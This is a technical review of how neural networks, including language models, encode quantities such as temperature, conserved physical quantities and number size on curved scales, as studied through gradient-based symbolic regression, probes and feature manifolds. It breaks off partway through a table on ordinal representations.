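### Seven classifiers

Wetzel tested the method on seven networks that sorted points into two classes. Each data set had 10,000 points with 1% noise, and each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In six of the experiments, a point's class depended on whether a known quantity exceeded a threshold. For comparison, Wetzel ran the same search program on the class labels, without a network.

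| Experiment | Quantity that determined the class | Result from the network's gradients | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | Correct formula | Found |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | Approximation, after squaring | Not found |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | Correct formula | Found |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ | 3.125 in place of π, after rescaling and squaring | Found |
| 5 | x₁ exp(−(x₂² + x₃²)/2) | 0.479 in place of ½ | Not found |
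| 6 | x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | Subtraction in place of division | Not found |

Experiment 2 produced a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, printed as −0.712x₁ + x₂. Wetzel divides it by 0.712 and squares it to get x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². But the printed minus sign would make the middle term negative, so the intended sum is presumably 0.712x₁ + x₂.

Even with the corrected sign, the match is only approximate, because the level sets of a weighted sum are straight lines, while those of the true quantity are curves. When both inputs are positive, however, these curves are almost straight, and the true gradient's direction varies by only about 3°. Along the line 0.712x₁ + x₂ = 2, the true quantity is 8.0 at x₁ = 0, 8.2 at x₁ = 1 and 8.1 at x₁ = 2, but only 4.8 at x₁ = −4. A low loss can therefore show that two formulas agree over the sampled range, but not that they agree elsewhere.

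For experiment 4, Wetzel also describes dividing by 0.32 and squaring. The squaring may not be necessary, because 1/0.32 is exactly 3.125, so division alone would turn 0.32 exp(x₁ − x₂) − x₃ into the stated result.

In experiment 6, the search returned the numerator minus the denominator. Wetzel suggests that it found a Taylor approximation, a simpler expression that is accurate near a particular value. But the network may have learned the difference itself, in which case the search interpreted it correctly. The class changes where the ratio equals 1, which is also where the difference equals 0, so the two formulas have the same boundary and parallel gradients along it. The labels don't otherwise determine how the network's activation should vary away from the boundary.

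Direct search found three of the six formulas. It also found almost exact thresholds, which the gradient method cannot recover. Wetzel gives several reasons why gradients might do better. Every point provides a direction, whereas direct search learns only from points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The network also smooths out noise, and the search does not have to spend part of the formula on a threshold. But the comparison somewhat favors the gradient method, since it allowed a further transformation and accepted approximations. Wetzel also chose the formula on each Pareto front that came closest to the known answer. In experiment 5, the correct formula was on a flat part of the front, so someone who didn't know the answer could easily have missed it.

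Experiment 7 tested whether imitating a network's decisions is enough to explain them. In one class, both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were greater than 1, and in the other both were less than 1, so either product alone was enough to separate the classes. Direct search found x₁x₂. The gradient method found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's activations correlated very strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product. The two formulas could classify new data differently. If x₁x₂ is 1.2 and x₃x₄ is 0.1, the first product is above its threshold of 1, but the sum is 1.3, well below its natural threshold of 2.

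Symbolic regression can also target a unit's activations instead of the class labels. *SymTorch* (2026) presents software that does this for parts of a network and can replace them with the resulting formula. Such a formula must reproduce φ as well as g, because the following layers depend on the unit's original scale. For a unit that stores ln(v₁² + v₂²), the formula must therefore include the logarithm, which the gradient method can leave out.

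### Conserved quantities in Siamese networks

A classifier's labels come from a threshold on some quantity. Patel and Wetzel then studied Siamese networks, whose training data contain only comparisons. A Siamese network consists of copies of one network that share all their weights. Each copy processes a different input, and the loss depends on the distances between the copies' activations. Researchers first used Siamese networks to compare fingerprints and signatures.

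Patel and Wetzel used three copies of a network, each with a single latent unit, and trained them with the triplet loss. In the experiments on motion, the anchor and the similar input were measurements of a particle at two points on the same trajectory, and the dissimilar input came from a different trajectory. To tell the trajectories apart, the network needs a quantity that stays constant along each one, such as energy. In other experiments, the similar input was a transformed version of the anchor, for example the same matrix in different coordinates.

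| Experiment | System | Conserved or invariant quantity | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | Matrices with 2, 3 or 4 rows | Trace, the sum of the diagonal entries | Trace; for 2 rows, divided by −0.878 |
| 2 | Matrices with 2 rows | Determinant, A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ | Same, with the sign reversed |
| 4 | Antisymmetric matrices with 3 rows | A₁₂² + A₂₃² + A₁₃² | Equivalent, with the sign reversed |
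| 6 | Electric and magnetic fields | E₁B₁ + E₂B₂ + E₃B₃ | Same |
| 7 | Particle with potential energy x²/2 | v²/2 + x²/2 | v² + x² |
| 8 | Potential energy sin x | v²/2 + sin x | v² + 2 sin x |
| 9 | Potential energy x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| 10 | Potential energy x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v²/2 + x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| 11 | Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum, x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | Same, with the sign reversed |
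| 12 | Events in spacetime | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² | Same, with the sign reversed |

All twelve formulas match the known quantity up to a change of scale and small errors in the constants. In experiment 10, for example, doubling the energy gives 2 exp(x + 1), which equals exp(x + 1.693). As with the classifiers, Patel and Wetzel picked the closest formula from each Pareto front. In some cases, the network at first learned only a polynomial approximation, which they corrected by sampling inputs from a wider range. In experiment 9, another formula on the front used exp(x²), which agrees with the correct expression up to the fourth power of x, apart from a constant.

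Because there was only one latent unit, Patel and Wetzel could also plot its activation against the true quantity. The plots for the trace were almost straight, as Patel and Wetzel had expected, because the trace is a sum and a network can compute it without any non-linear function. Most of the other plots were curved. This is direct evidence that small networks store physical quantities on non-linear scales, though Patel and Wetzel only plot the curvature and don't measure it. For most of the experiments, the plots also show a strong correlation, so the curves are far from arbitrary.

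Patel and Wetzel suspect a publication bias towards linear encodings. If the usual tools work only when a quantity is stored almost linearly, researchers will publish those cases and drop the rest. This is plausible, but they give no count of failed attempts. SciNet is a partial counterexample, because Iten and colleagues state that it worked on every example they tested and that they did not select examples by success. But four toy systems chosen by one group do not show how often non-linear encodings go unreported.

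### When parallel gradients are not enough

The chain rule step is correct, but Wetzel's claim that the two equivalence classes are identical needs some correction. He infers from φ being invertible that its slope is never zero, but the scale ((T − 20)/15)³ from the electricity example is invertible and has zero slope at 20 °C. There the unit's gradient is zero although the temperature's is not, so the unit belongs to the first class but not the second. The claim holds if we ignore such points or require the inverse of φ to be differentiable too. In practice, the problem only affects inputs near points of zero slope, where small errors can dominate the gradient.

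A more serious problem, which neither paper discusses, concerns the shape of the data. Suppose a network receives temperature and humidity. In its data set, days up to 10 °C occur at every humidity, but warmer days are either very dry or very humid. On a chart with temperature as the height, the data form a letter U. Now let the unit store

- f = T on all days up to 10 °C and on warmer humid days;
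- f = T + (T − 10)²/20 on warmer dry days.

The two expressions have the same value and the same slope at 10 °C, so f is smooth. Its gradient points straight up the chart everywhere, as the gradient of T does. But at 30 °C, the activation is 30 on a humid day and 50 on a dry day, so no single φ can map T to both values.

This domain is closed, bounded and free of holes, so it meets Wetzel's conditions. His proof builds φ by adding up slopes along a path through the data, and it assumes that the factor between the two gradients depends only on the value of g. In the U, the factor also depends on the arm. The proof needs the further condition that every level set is connected, so that one can move between any two days with the same temperature without leaving the data or changing the temperature. The argument can work on a domain with a hole if this condition holds, as it does for the distance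 from the centre of a ring-shaped domain.

The remedy is to plot the activation against the recovered formula. In the U-shaped example, the points would split into two branches above 10 °C. When the level sets may be disconnected, only such a plot can distinguish one distortion from two, although Patel and Wetzel describe their own plots as illustrations that the method does not need.

Gradients also include directions in which the training data may not constrain the network. In experiment 2, Patel and Wetzel had to keep the network from learning the trace, so they gave all the matrices in a triplet the same trace. A unit that stored the determinant plus the square of the trace would have had the same loss, because the extra term cancels within each triplet, but its gradients would have pointed in different directions. The search recovered the determinant alone, so the network evidently did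 not add such a term, although the loss would not have penalized it.

The method cannot identify a formula that has only one input, T, because the normalised gradient is then just +1 or −1 and is the same for every rising function of T. Each level set of such a function is a single point, so it has no shape to compare. The search would return T, the shortest formula, even if the true formula were T³ or exp(T). Wetzel acknowledges this limit. The method also needs inputs that can change by small amounts. A number written as text cannot change this way, since there is nothing between the symbols for 20 and 21.

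### From the formula back to a scale

Even a successful search produces a formula, not a measurement in a particular unit. The expressions v₁² + v₂² and ln(v₁² + v₂²) fit the gradients equally well, and the search selects the first only because it is shorter. Which formula is shortest depends on the operations the researcher allows. In Stevens's classification of measurement scales, the gradients determine an ordinal scale, except for its direction, and the search program selects one convenient way of writing it.

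The same ambiguity arises when the data come from a physical law. *From Data to Laws* (2026) describes a search for conserved quantities that selects the polynomial, of degree four or less, that varies least along each trajectory. For a frictionless mass on a spring, the energy E is a polynomial of degree two. Its square has degree four and is also conserved, so this criterion does not favor E over E².

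Once the formula is known, fitting the distortion is a problem with one input and one output. For the toy gas, let T = ks − 273.15, where k converts the sum of squares s to kelvin. The researcher plots u against s, sees an S-shaped curve, and fits it with u = tanh(as − 19.54), where a = k/15. The fit gives a and the offset 19.54, but converting s to degrees still requires k, and therefore a thermometer reading for at least one state of the gas.

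Both papers call φ an "uninterpretable transformation". This is partly right, because a trained network computes φ through many units, so the exact curve may have no short formula, and another training run can produce a different curve. But φ is a monotone function of one variable, so a few joined line segments or a low-degree polynomial will often describe it well enough to convert activations into values of g. Wetzel calls such a one-dimensional fit a minor challenge compared with finding the formula. Patel and Wetzel's curved plots therefore show that the network's scale differs from the textbook one, but they don't show that it is impossible to describe.

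Under an additional assumption, second derivatives can determine φ up to a change of unit and zero point. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) considers quantities that are sums of separate functions of each input, as v₁² + v₂² is. For any two different inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, define

R = (∂ᵢ∂ⱼf) / (∂ᵢf · ∂ⱼf),

where ∂ᵢ means the slope with respect to xᵢ. If f = φ(g) and g is such a sum, the separate functions cancel and R = φ″/φ′². The ratio must therefore be the same for every pair of inputs, which provides a test when there are at least three. The paper uses this as a sign that a hidden sum exists and then recovers the separate functions.

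The ratio also contains information about the distortion. Let ψ be the inverse of φ, the function that turns the activation back into g. Differentiating twice gives

ψ″(f)/ψ′(f) = −R.

For f = ln(v₁² + v₂²), R is −1 everywhere. The solution is ψ(f) = A·eᶠ + B, where A and B are arbitrary constants, so the exponential undoes the logarithm and leaves only the unit and zero point undetermined. For u, R is −2u/(1 − u²), and the solution is A·artanh(u) + B. This recovers a scale linear in temperature from the velocities and the activation, without temperature readings. The calculation needs accurate second derivatives. *NestyNet. III* reports relative errors of about one part in a thousand in the gradients of trained networks, which are already large enough to disturb another step of its method.

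Another way to fix the scale is to specify in advance how the stored variable enters the model. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) does this for a spreading cloud of particles whose density at time t is proportional to exp(−x²/t). It models the density as exp(−Z(t)·Y(x)), where Z is the stored variable, and learns both functions. Since Y turns out to be proportional to x², Z must be proportional to 1/t, the inverse of the cloud's variance, so dZ/dt ∝ −Z². The equation would have been simpler if the model had stored the variance, which grows at a constant rate. The form of a learned law can therefore depend on the scale of the stored variable.

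The straight scale that such an assumption selects may not be the one people use. Electrical power is voltage times current, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the calculation with R would turn a unit that encodes power into a scale of log watts. For the toy gas, the same calculation gives a scale linear in kelvin, because kinetic energies add.

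## How language models scale the size of numbers

A language model receives numbers as text, which rules out the gradient method. But each numeral has a known value, so researchers can compare activations with values directly. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly for whole layers rather than single hidden units. Their conclusions seem to conflict. They variously report that language models store numbers linearly, logarithmically, digit by digit, as a set of waves, or partly as strings of characters.

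### Probes for the logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue for a linear scale in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They gave 9,000 addition problems, with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. At each layer they trained a linear probe to predict the numbers in the problem. R² was high at every layer, and a probe with an extra layer of 256 ReLU units did no better. They concluded that the models encode values linearly, or nearly so.

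Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict log₂(x) rather than the number x. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because the numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion. Taken at face value, the result supports a logarithmic scale, although later papers cite it as evidence for a linear one.

The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that detected only how many digits a number has would reach an R² of 0.99 on these problems. In the first layer, the predictions formed a flat band for each digit count. The activations do contain more information than digit count, since probes for the actual numbers did better than probes for random numbers with the same number of digits. But at every layer, the probes got fewer than half of the numbers right to within 1%.

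In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) also trained linear probes for log₂(x), on seven openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts mixed two notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In Mistral-7B, the best probe for both notations together reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of about 2.3% of the number. On numbers taken from scientific papers on arXiv, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to about 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may store along different directions.

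On the synthetic data, a probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The activations along those directions therefore depend on how a number is written as well as on its size, so they do not encode size in Wetzel's sense. Training a probe on both notations gives a direction that works for both, but nothing shows that the model uses that direction.

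A linear probe on a whole layer can fit many smooth curves, so neither set of probes can show that the model itself uses a logarithmic scale. The main results of both studies also lack a probe for the plain value as a comparison.

### The direction of greatest variation

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most without any information about which number produced which activations. They used numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, and calculated each group's average position along this direction. They then fitted a factor β, the ratio of each step between consecutive averages to the step before it.

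If the positions were linear in the number, each step would be ten times as long as the last, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale, all steps are equal and β is 1. If β is below 1, the scale compresses large numbers even more than a logarithm does. For a power law, the exponent is log₁₀ β.

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with the numbers' actual values. For each method, they used the layer with the best fit.

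| Model | β, greatest variation | β, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Along the direction of greatest variation, every model's spacing of numbers is roughly logarithmic or more compressed. A β of 1.33 corresponds to an exponent of only 0.12, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the higher β values as approaching linear spacing. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because the numbers were only weakly in order along this direction (a Spearman correlation of 0.41, compared with at least 0.93 in the other models).

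Partial least squares gives exponents from 0.06 to about 1.2, although the highest, for Mistral, is very uncertain. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that this method distorts the spacing to fit its target. But it can only select directions that exist in the activations, so the results also fit the simpler description that a model contains several directions with different scales. Principal component analysis selects the direction with the most variance, which accounted for 31% to 60% of the variance in these models. Later layers do not necessarily use that direction.

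In a control experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters of about the same length. The strings varied less along a single direction than the numbers did, which suggests that numbers have a structure of their own. In Pythia, however, β was almost the same for the strings (0.53) as for the numbers (0.54), and the strings were also largely in order of length. Random letters have no magnitude, so at least in Pythia, part of the compression may come from the length of the text.

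AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested facts that models have to recall, such as birth years and populations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations kept birth years fairly well in order, with a correlation of 0.84, but in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B the correlation was 0.03. For populations, the correlation was about 0.6 in both models, which they considered too low to make the spacing meaningful.

### Circles, waves and strings

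In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, an answer of 633 or 823 is more likely than 834. These errors look like mistakes in single digits, whereas a smooth scale of size, whether linear or logarithmic, would probably produce small errors.

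They therefore looked for each digit separately. Their probes place the ten digits evenly around a circle, so that digit t is at an angle of 36° × t and 9 is next to 0. For each digit of a number, a linear map predicts the coordinates of its point on the circle. The probes recovered every digit of 91% of unseen numbers up to 2,000 for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other number bases, accuracy was at most about 20%.

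When Levy and Geva placed whole numbers on a single circle with 2,000 positions, their probe was right less than 1% of the time. They take this as evidence against a direct code for value, but the test is extremely strict because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart. A probe that was off by 2% would nearly always fail, even though it would give a good idea of the number's size. Levy and Geva also acknowledge that a model may hold several redundant codes at once.

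To check that the model uses the circles, the researchers moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. They then asked the model to add zero to the number. It gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, but about half of the answers were close. Shifting the activations along a linear direction produced the intended number in less than 1% of cases. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports circular layouts of digits in deeper layers and poor results from linear probes on three-digit arithmetic.

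If a point goes round a circle once every ten numbers, its coordinates rise and fall like a sine wave with a period of ten. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) looked for waves with many different periods. They studied models in which each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. Each token has an input embedding, a list of values that the model looks up before its first layer.

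A set of waves can identify a number the way the hands of a clock identify a time. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, but a slower wave has a different value at each. Each wave both rises and falls over the whole range, so none encodes the number's size on its own, but together they can determine it exactly.

Kadlčík and colleagues compared a probe built from waves with a linear probe, a logarithmic one and one based on binary digits. They tested each on numbers it had not seen in training and counted an answer as correct only if it was the exact integer. The wave probe was almost always the best and came close to perfect accuracy in most models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little sign of waves, yet it made errors in only 0.05% of additions, so accurate addition evidently does not require embeddings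 of this form.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), extended the result from embeddings to inner layers and from isolated numbers to ordinary sentences. In six models from three families, wave probes were more than 80% accurate at nearly every layer, with most of the exceptions in the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about any study that used only artificial prompts.

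A model can also treat a numeral as a string of characters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The edit distance is the number of characters to change, add or remove to turn one string into the other. The numerical distance is based on logarithms and equals one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so it is 0.5 for 100 and 200, and also for 400 and 800.

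On average, the logarithmic numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, the edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Replacing the logarithmic distance with plain differences lowered the combined figure to 57%. The relative importance of the two distances varied widely between models. In Llama-3.1-70B the numerical distance explained far more than the edit distance, while in GPT-4o they explained almost the same amount. Labelling the numerals as integers in the prompt weakened the influence of spelling but did not remove it.

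These ratings are outputs, and their structure could differ from that of the activations that produced them. Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on an inner layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output of the probe for numerical distance correlated with that distance at 0.92, but it also correlated with edit distance at 0.39.

### Cacioli's comparison of distances

Cacioli tried to resolve this dispute with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size. The work is a preprint by a single author and covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but he published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow requests.

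The 26 numbers ranged from 1 to 1,000. Cacioli put each into five sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and averaged the activations over the sentences. He then compared the distances between these averages with the differences between the numbers, between their logarithms and between the numbers raised to a power. He did the same for 19 durations between one second and one year and for 14 lengths between one metre and 1,000 kilometres.

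The logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three quantities and the upper 16 layers of each model. Its rank correlation with the measured distances was between 0.68 and 0.96, though Cacioli elsewhere gives 0.68 as the lowest R² instead. For numbers in Llama's best layers, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while plain differences explained only 14% to 32%. The logarithmic pattern also fitted better in a Qwen model that he added later, but it explained at most about 54% of the variance before the final layer.

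Longer numerals usually stand for larger numbers, so a representation of length could resemble a logarithmic scale. Cacioli found unusually large gaps where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10. But when he separated the effect of length from that of the logarithm, the logarithm alone accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance and the number of digits for 8% to 15%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. This analysis doesn't test for Levy and Geva's circles, because they represent the values of the digits rather than how many there are.

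Cacioli estimated the frequency exponent of −0.77, used earlier to derive a scale from efficient coding, by counting about six million whole numbers in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. OpenWebText is only a stand-in for the models' training text, which their developers have not published. Cacioli also predicted from efficient coding that precision would decline steadily towards larger numbers. This held in Llama but failed in Mistral and Qwen.

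### A logarithmic pattern without a matching ability

Cacioli found that a model whose activations place durations in logarithmic order may still be unable to tell which of two durations is longer. On questions that compared quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. For durations and lengths, both models scored between 47% and 50%, which is no better than guessing.

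The likely reason is that the questions mixed units. In a separate check, Cacioli found that the same quantity in two units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, produced less similar activations than two different quantities in the same unit. His plan called for repeating the test with a single unit if this happened, but he did not do so. The models may therefore be able to compare durations but fail to convert between units.

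The check also weakens the claim about the scale. If 120 seconds and 2 minutes give clearly different activations, the activations depend on more than duration. The longer durations in the test were given in longer units, from seconds up to a year, so some of the logarithmic pattern could reflect the order of the unit words. So the evidence for a logarithmic scale is considerably stronger for numbers than for time or space.

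Yuchi and colleagues report a similar gap for numbers in mixed notation. When asked which of two numbers was larger, given one example, the seven open models were right 50% to 70% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the same models' activations was right 93% to 99% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, since it had been trained for this task and the models had not. Once the models were trained on the task, they were right 92% of the time on average.

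Cacioli then tested whether the models use the logarithmic direction when they compare numbers. During 200 comparison questions, he added multiples of either that direction or one of ten random directions to the activations and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. In layer 5 of Llama, the logarithmic direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect.

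Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that compare numbers. The contrast is much smaller in Mistral, where the ratio was 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one. Even in Llama's layer 5, the average change was under 3 percentage points. Cacioli also added the layer comparison to the original plan, because the first test was so easy that the models almost always answered correctly. He acknowledges that late layers may use the size of a number in a way that a shift along one direction cannot reveal.

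### How much one logarithmic scale explains

Cacioli argues that a logarithmic scale can pass a test for linearity over a short range, just as u looks almost linear between 10 and 30 °C. Suppose a direction stores exactly log(x), and someone fits a straight line to recover x. For evenly spread numbers, R² is 0.99 from 500 to 1,000, 0.93 from 100 to 1,000, and 0.77 from 1 to 1,000.

But the study by Zhu and colleagues, which Cacioli offers as the example, is a different case. Its problems used numbers of up to 10 digits, for which the same straight line would have an R² of only about 0.30. The probes succeeded because their target was already a logarithm. Cacioli mistakenly describes the study as finding that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one. Zhu's result does not contradict the logarithmic one, although the study's title includes the word "linearly".

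A linear probe could also recover the plain value over a wide range by using directions other than the dominant one, as in the earlier layer with the activations 10u and T/100. If the distances between activations were exactly proportional to differences in the logarithm, all the activations would lie on one straight line, and a linear probe could recover only the logarithm. In practice, the logarithm leaves at least 12% of the variance in the distances unexplained, and the results from partial least squares suggest that this remainder may contain directions with a different scale.

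The circles and waves are harder to reconcile with a logarithmic scale. On a circle, or any combination of circles, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 1 and 2 are exactly as far apart as 901 and 902. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are more than 600 times as far apart as 901 and 902. Neither circles alone nor a logarithmic scale alone could therefore account for a layer that has both circles and logarithmic distances.

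The same layer can contain both circles and a logarithmic scale if they occupy different directions. This seems likely, because Levy and Geva found circles and Cacioli found logarithmic distances in overlapping layers of versions of the same two models. The two codes would also be useful for different tasks. A logarithmic scale with a 2% error is accurate enough to judge whether 580 is large in its context, but not to add 1 to it. Levy and Geva point out that separate digits are more robust for exact work, because a little noise will not turn one digit into another.

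Cacioli's data can't show whether the circles are there. Of his 26 numbers, 16 end in zero, so a wave with a period of ten has the same value for all of them, and above 10 no two of his numbers are consecutive. He planned to run a separate search for periodic codes only if the other patterns fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20. They didn't, so he never ran it, but a good fit to the logarithm does not rule out a second code. A more informative test would measure the distances between 1 and 2, 901 and 902, and 500 and 1,000 in the same layer.

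The spelling of numbers also has an influence that no scale of size can explain. The number 785 differs from 685 by one character and from 791 by two, although 791 is much closer in value. Marjieh and colleagues turned this into a practical problem, in which a model has to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when the concentration needed is 785.

On such problems, Llama-3.1-8B made the wrong choice 37% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11% of the time and GPT-4o almost never. With five-digit numbers, the Llama models' error rates rose to 47% and 19%. The influence of spelling on decisions therefore varies greatly between models, and it was weaker in the larger Llama model.

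It is unclear whether the logarithmic spacing also changes with model size. No one appears to have repeated Cacioli's measurements on larger models. Kadlčík and colleagues examined models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only their input embeddings, and Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion. Marjieh and colleagues collected similarity ratings from six models, some with far more than 8 billion parameters, and on average a logarithmic distance fit the ratings better than a linear one. This supports logarithmic spacing in larger models only indirectly, because the ratings do not show the scale of the activations that produced them.

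## Quantities laid out along curves across many units

A layer can encode a quantity precisely even when no single unit does. Suppose three units respond most strongly at 10, 20 and 30 °C, and each falls off on both sides of its peak. At 13 °C the first unit is very active, the second less active, and the third barely active. Each unit gives the same activation at two different temperatures, so none of them encodes temperature in Wetzel's sense or has a distortion φ to recover. But the three activations together determine the temperature. As the temperature rises from 0 to 40 °C, the list of activations traces a curve through activation space. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold, and use the same name for a surface that represents a quantity with several dimensions, such as colour.

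### Bending and spacing

Part of a circle is the simplest example. Let two units compute cos θ and sin θ, where θ is 2.25° for every degree Celsius. Between 0 and 40 °C their activations run along a quarter of a circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A temperature's position along the curve is the length of the stretch between the starting point and the point for that temperature:

s(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ‖dx/dt‖ dt,

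where x(t) is the list of activations at temperature t. Here s grows by 0.39 for every ten degrees, so the curve bends but its spacing is even.

The running example, u = tanh((T − 20)/15), is the reverse case. Its values lie on a straight line because u is a single number, but they are unevenly spaced. Bending and uneven spacing can also occur together. If θ ran from 0° to 90° in proportion to u instead of T, the points would lie on the same quarter circle, but the four ten-degree steps in T would cover about 15°, 30°, 30° and 15° of it. The relation between s and T therefore plays the role that φ plays for a single unit.

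Bending the line of temperatures into a curve makes new quantities available to later layers. On the evenly spaced quarter circle, the weighted sum 20 + 19.7(sin θ − cos θ) gives the temperature to within 0.7 °C. The weighted sum cos θ + sin θ is highest at 20 °C and lower at both ends, so it detects mild weather. If the temperatures lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would only rise, only fall or stay constant as the temperature increased.

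### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a language model must work out whether the next word fits, although its input is a series of tokens with no character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer Anthropic, does this. They wrapped prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

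After the model's second layer, a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, even though the model's scale is curved. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that needs six directions to account for 95% of its variance. In a learned dictionary, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches widen as the count rises, much as a unit that flattens at high values distinguishes them less finely.

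The model uses this curve. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another in only the six directions changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six directions harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve that bends through six dimensions represents counts better than one dimension or 150 would. With one dimension per count, the model could separate every pair of counts, but it would need 150 dimensions, and 41 would be no more similar to 42 than to 140. With only one dimension, the model would have to keep 41 and 42 far enough apart to withstand noise, so the largest counts would need enormous activations. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length between steps, which would squeeze the largest counts together. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without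 large activations. Its drawback is a ripple in the similarity between two counts, which falls below zero as they move apart and then rises slightly again.

The curve also helps the model compare two counts. An attention head, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, computes one vector for the current token and one for each earlier token, and draws most on the earlier tokens whose vectors have the largest inner product with the current one. Suppose the current count i is stored at an angle iα on a circle, and the line width k at an angle kα. If the head's weights rotate the count by cα, the inner product is

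cos((k − i − c)α),

which peaks when c characters remain, whatever the width. With plain numbers, the inner product would be i·k. That is 2,250 both for 45 characters in a line of 50 and for 30 characters in a line of 75, although the first line is almost full and the second is not.

Some of the model's heads work in this way on the actual curve. Before such a head applies its weights, the best-matching vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and the best-matching count is slightly below the width. One head is not enough, because the first one the group describes responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads peak at different distances, and summing the heads' outputs distinguishes these cases. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost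 perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

Some of the counting heads also attend to a pair of @ signs, which marks positions in listings of code changes. As the researchers predicted from the mechanism, inserting this pair into ordinary prose diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect.

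### One axis or five

The line-breaking study covers one model, on a task the model performs well. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B). For each quantity, they averaged the activations at each value and counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance among the averages. They also trained linear probes and tested them on held-out tokens. The scores below are each model's best. They are R² for the size of numbers and accuracy for the other quantities.

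| Quantity | Directions needed | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth of brackets, 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.53–0.57 |
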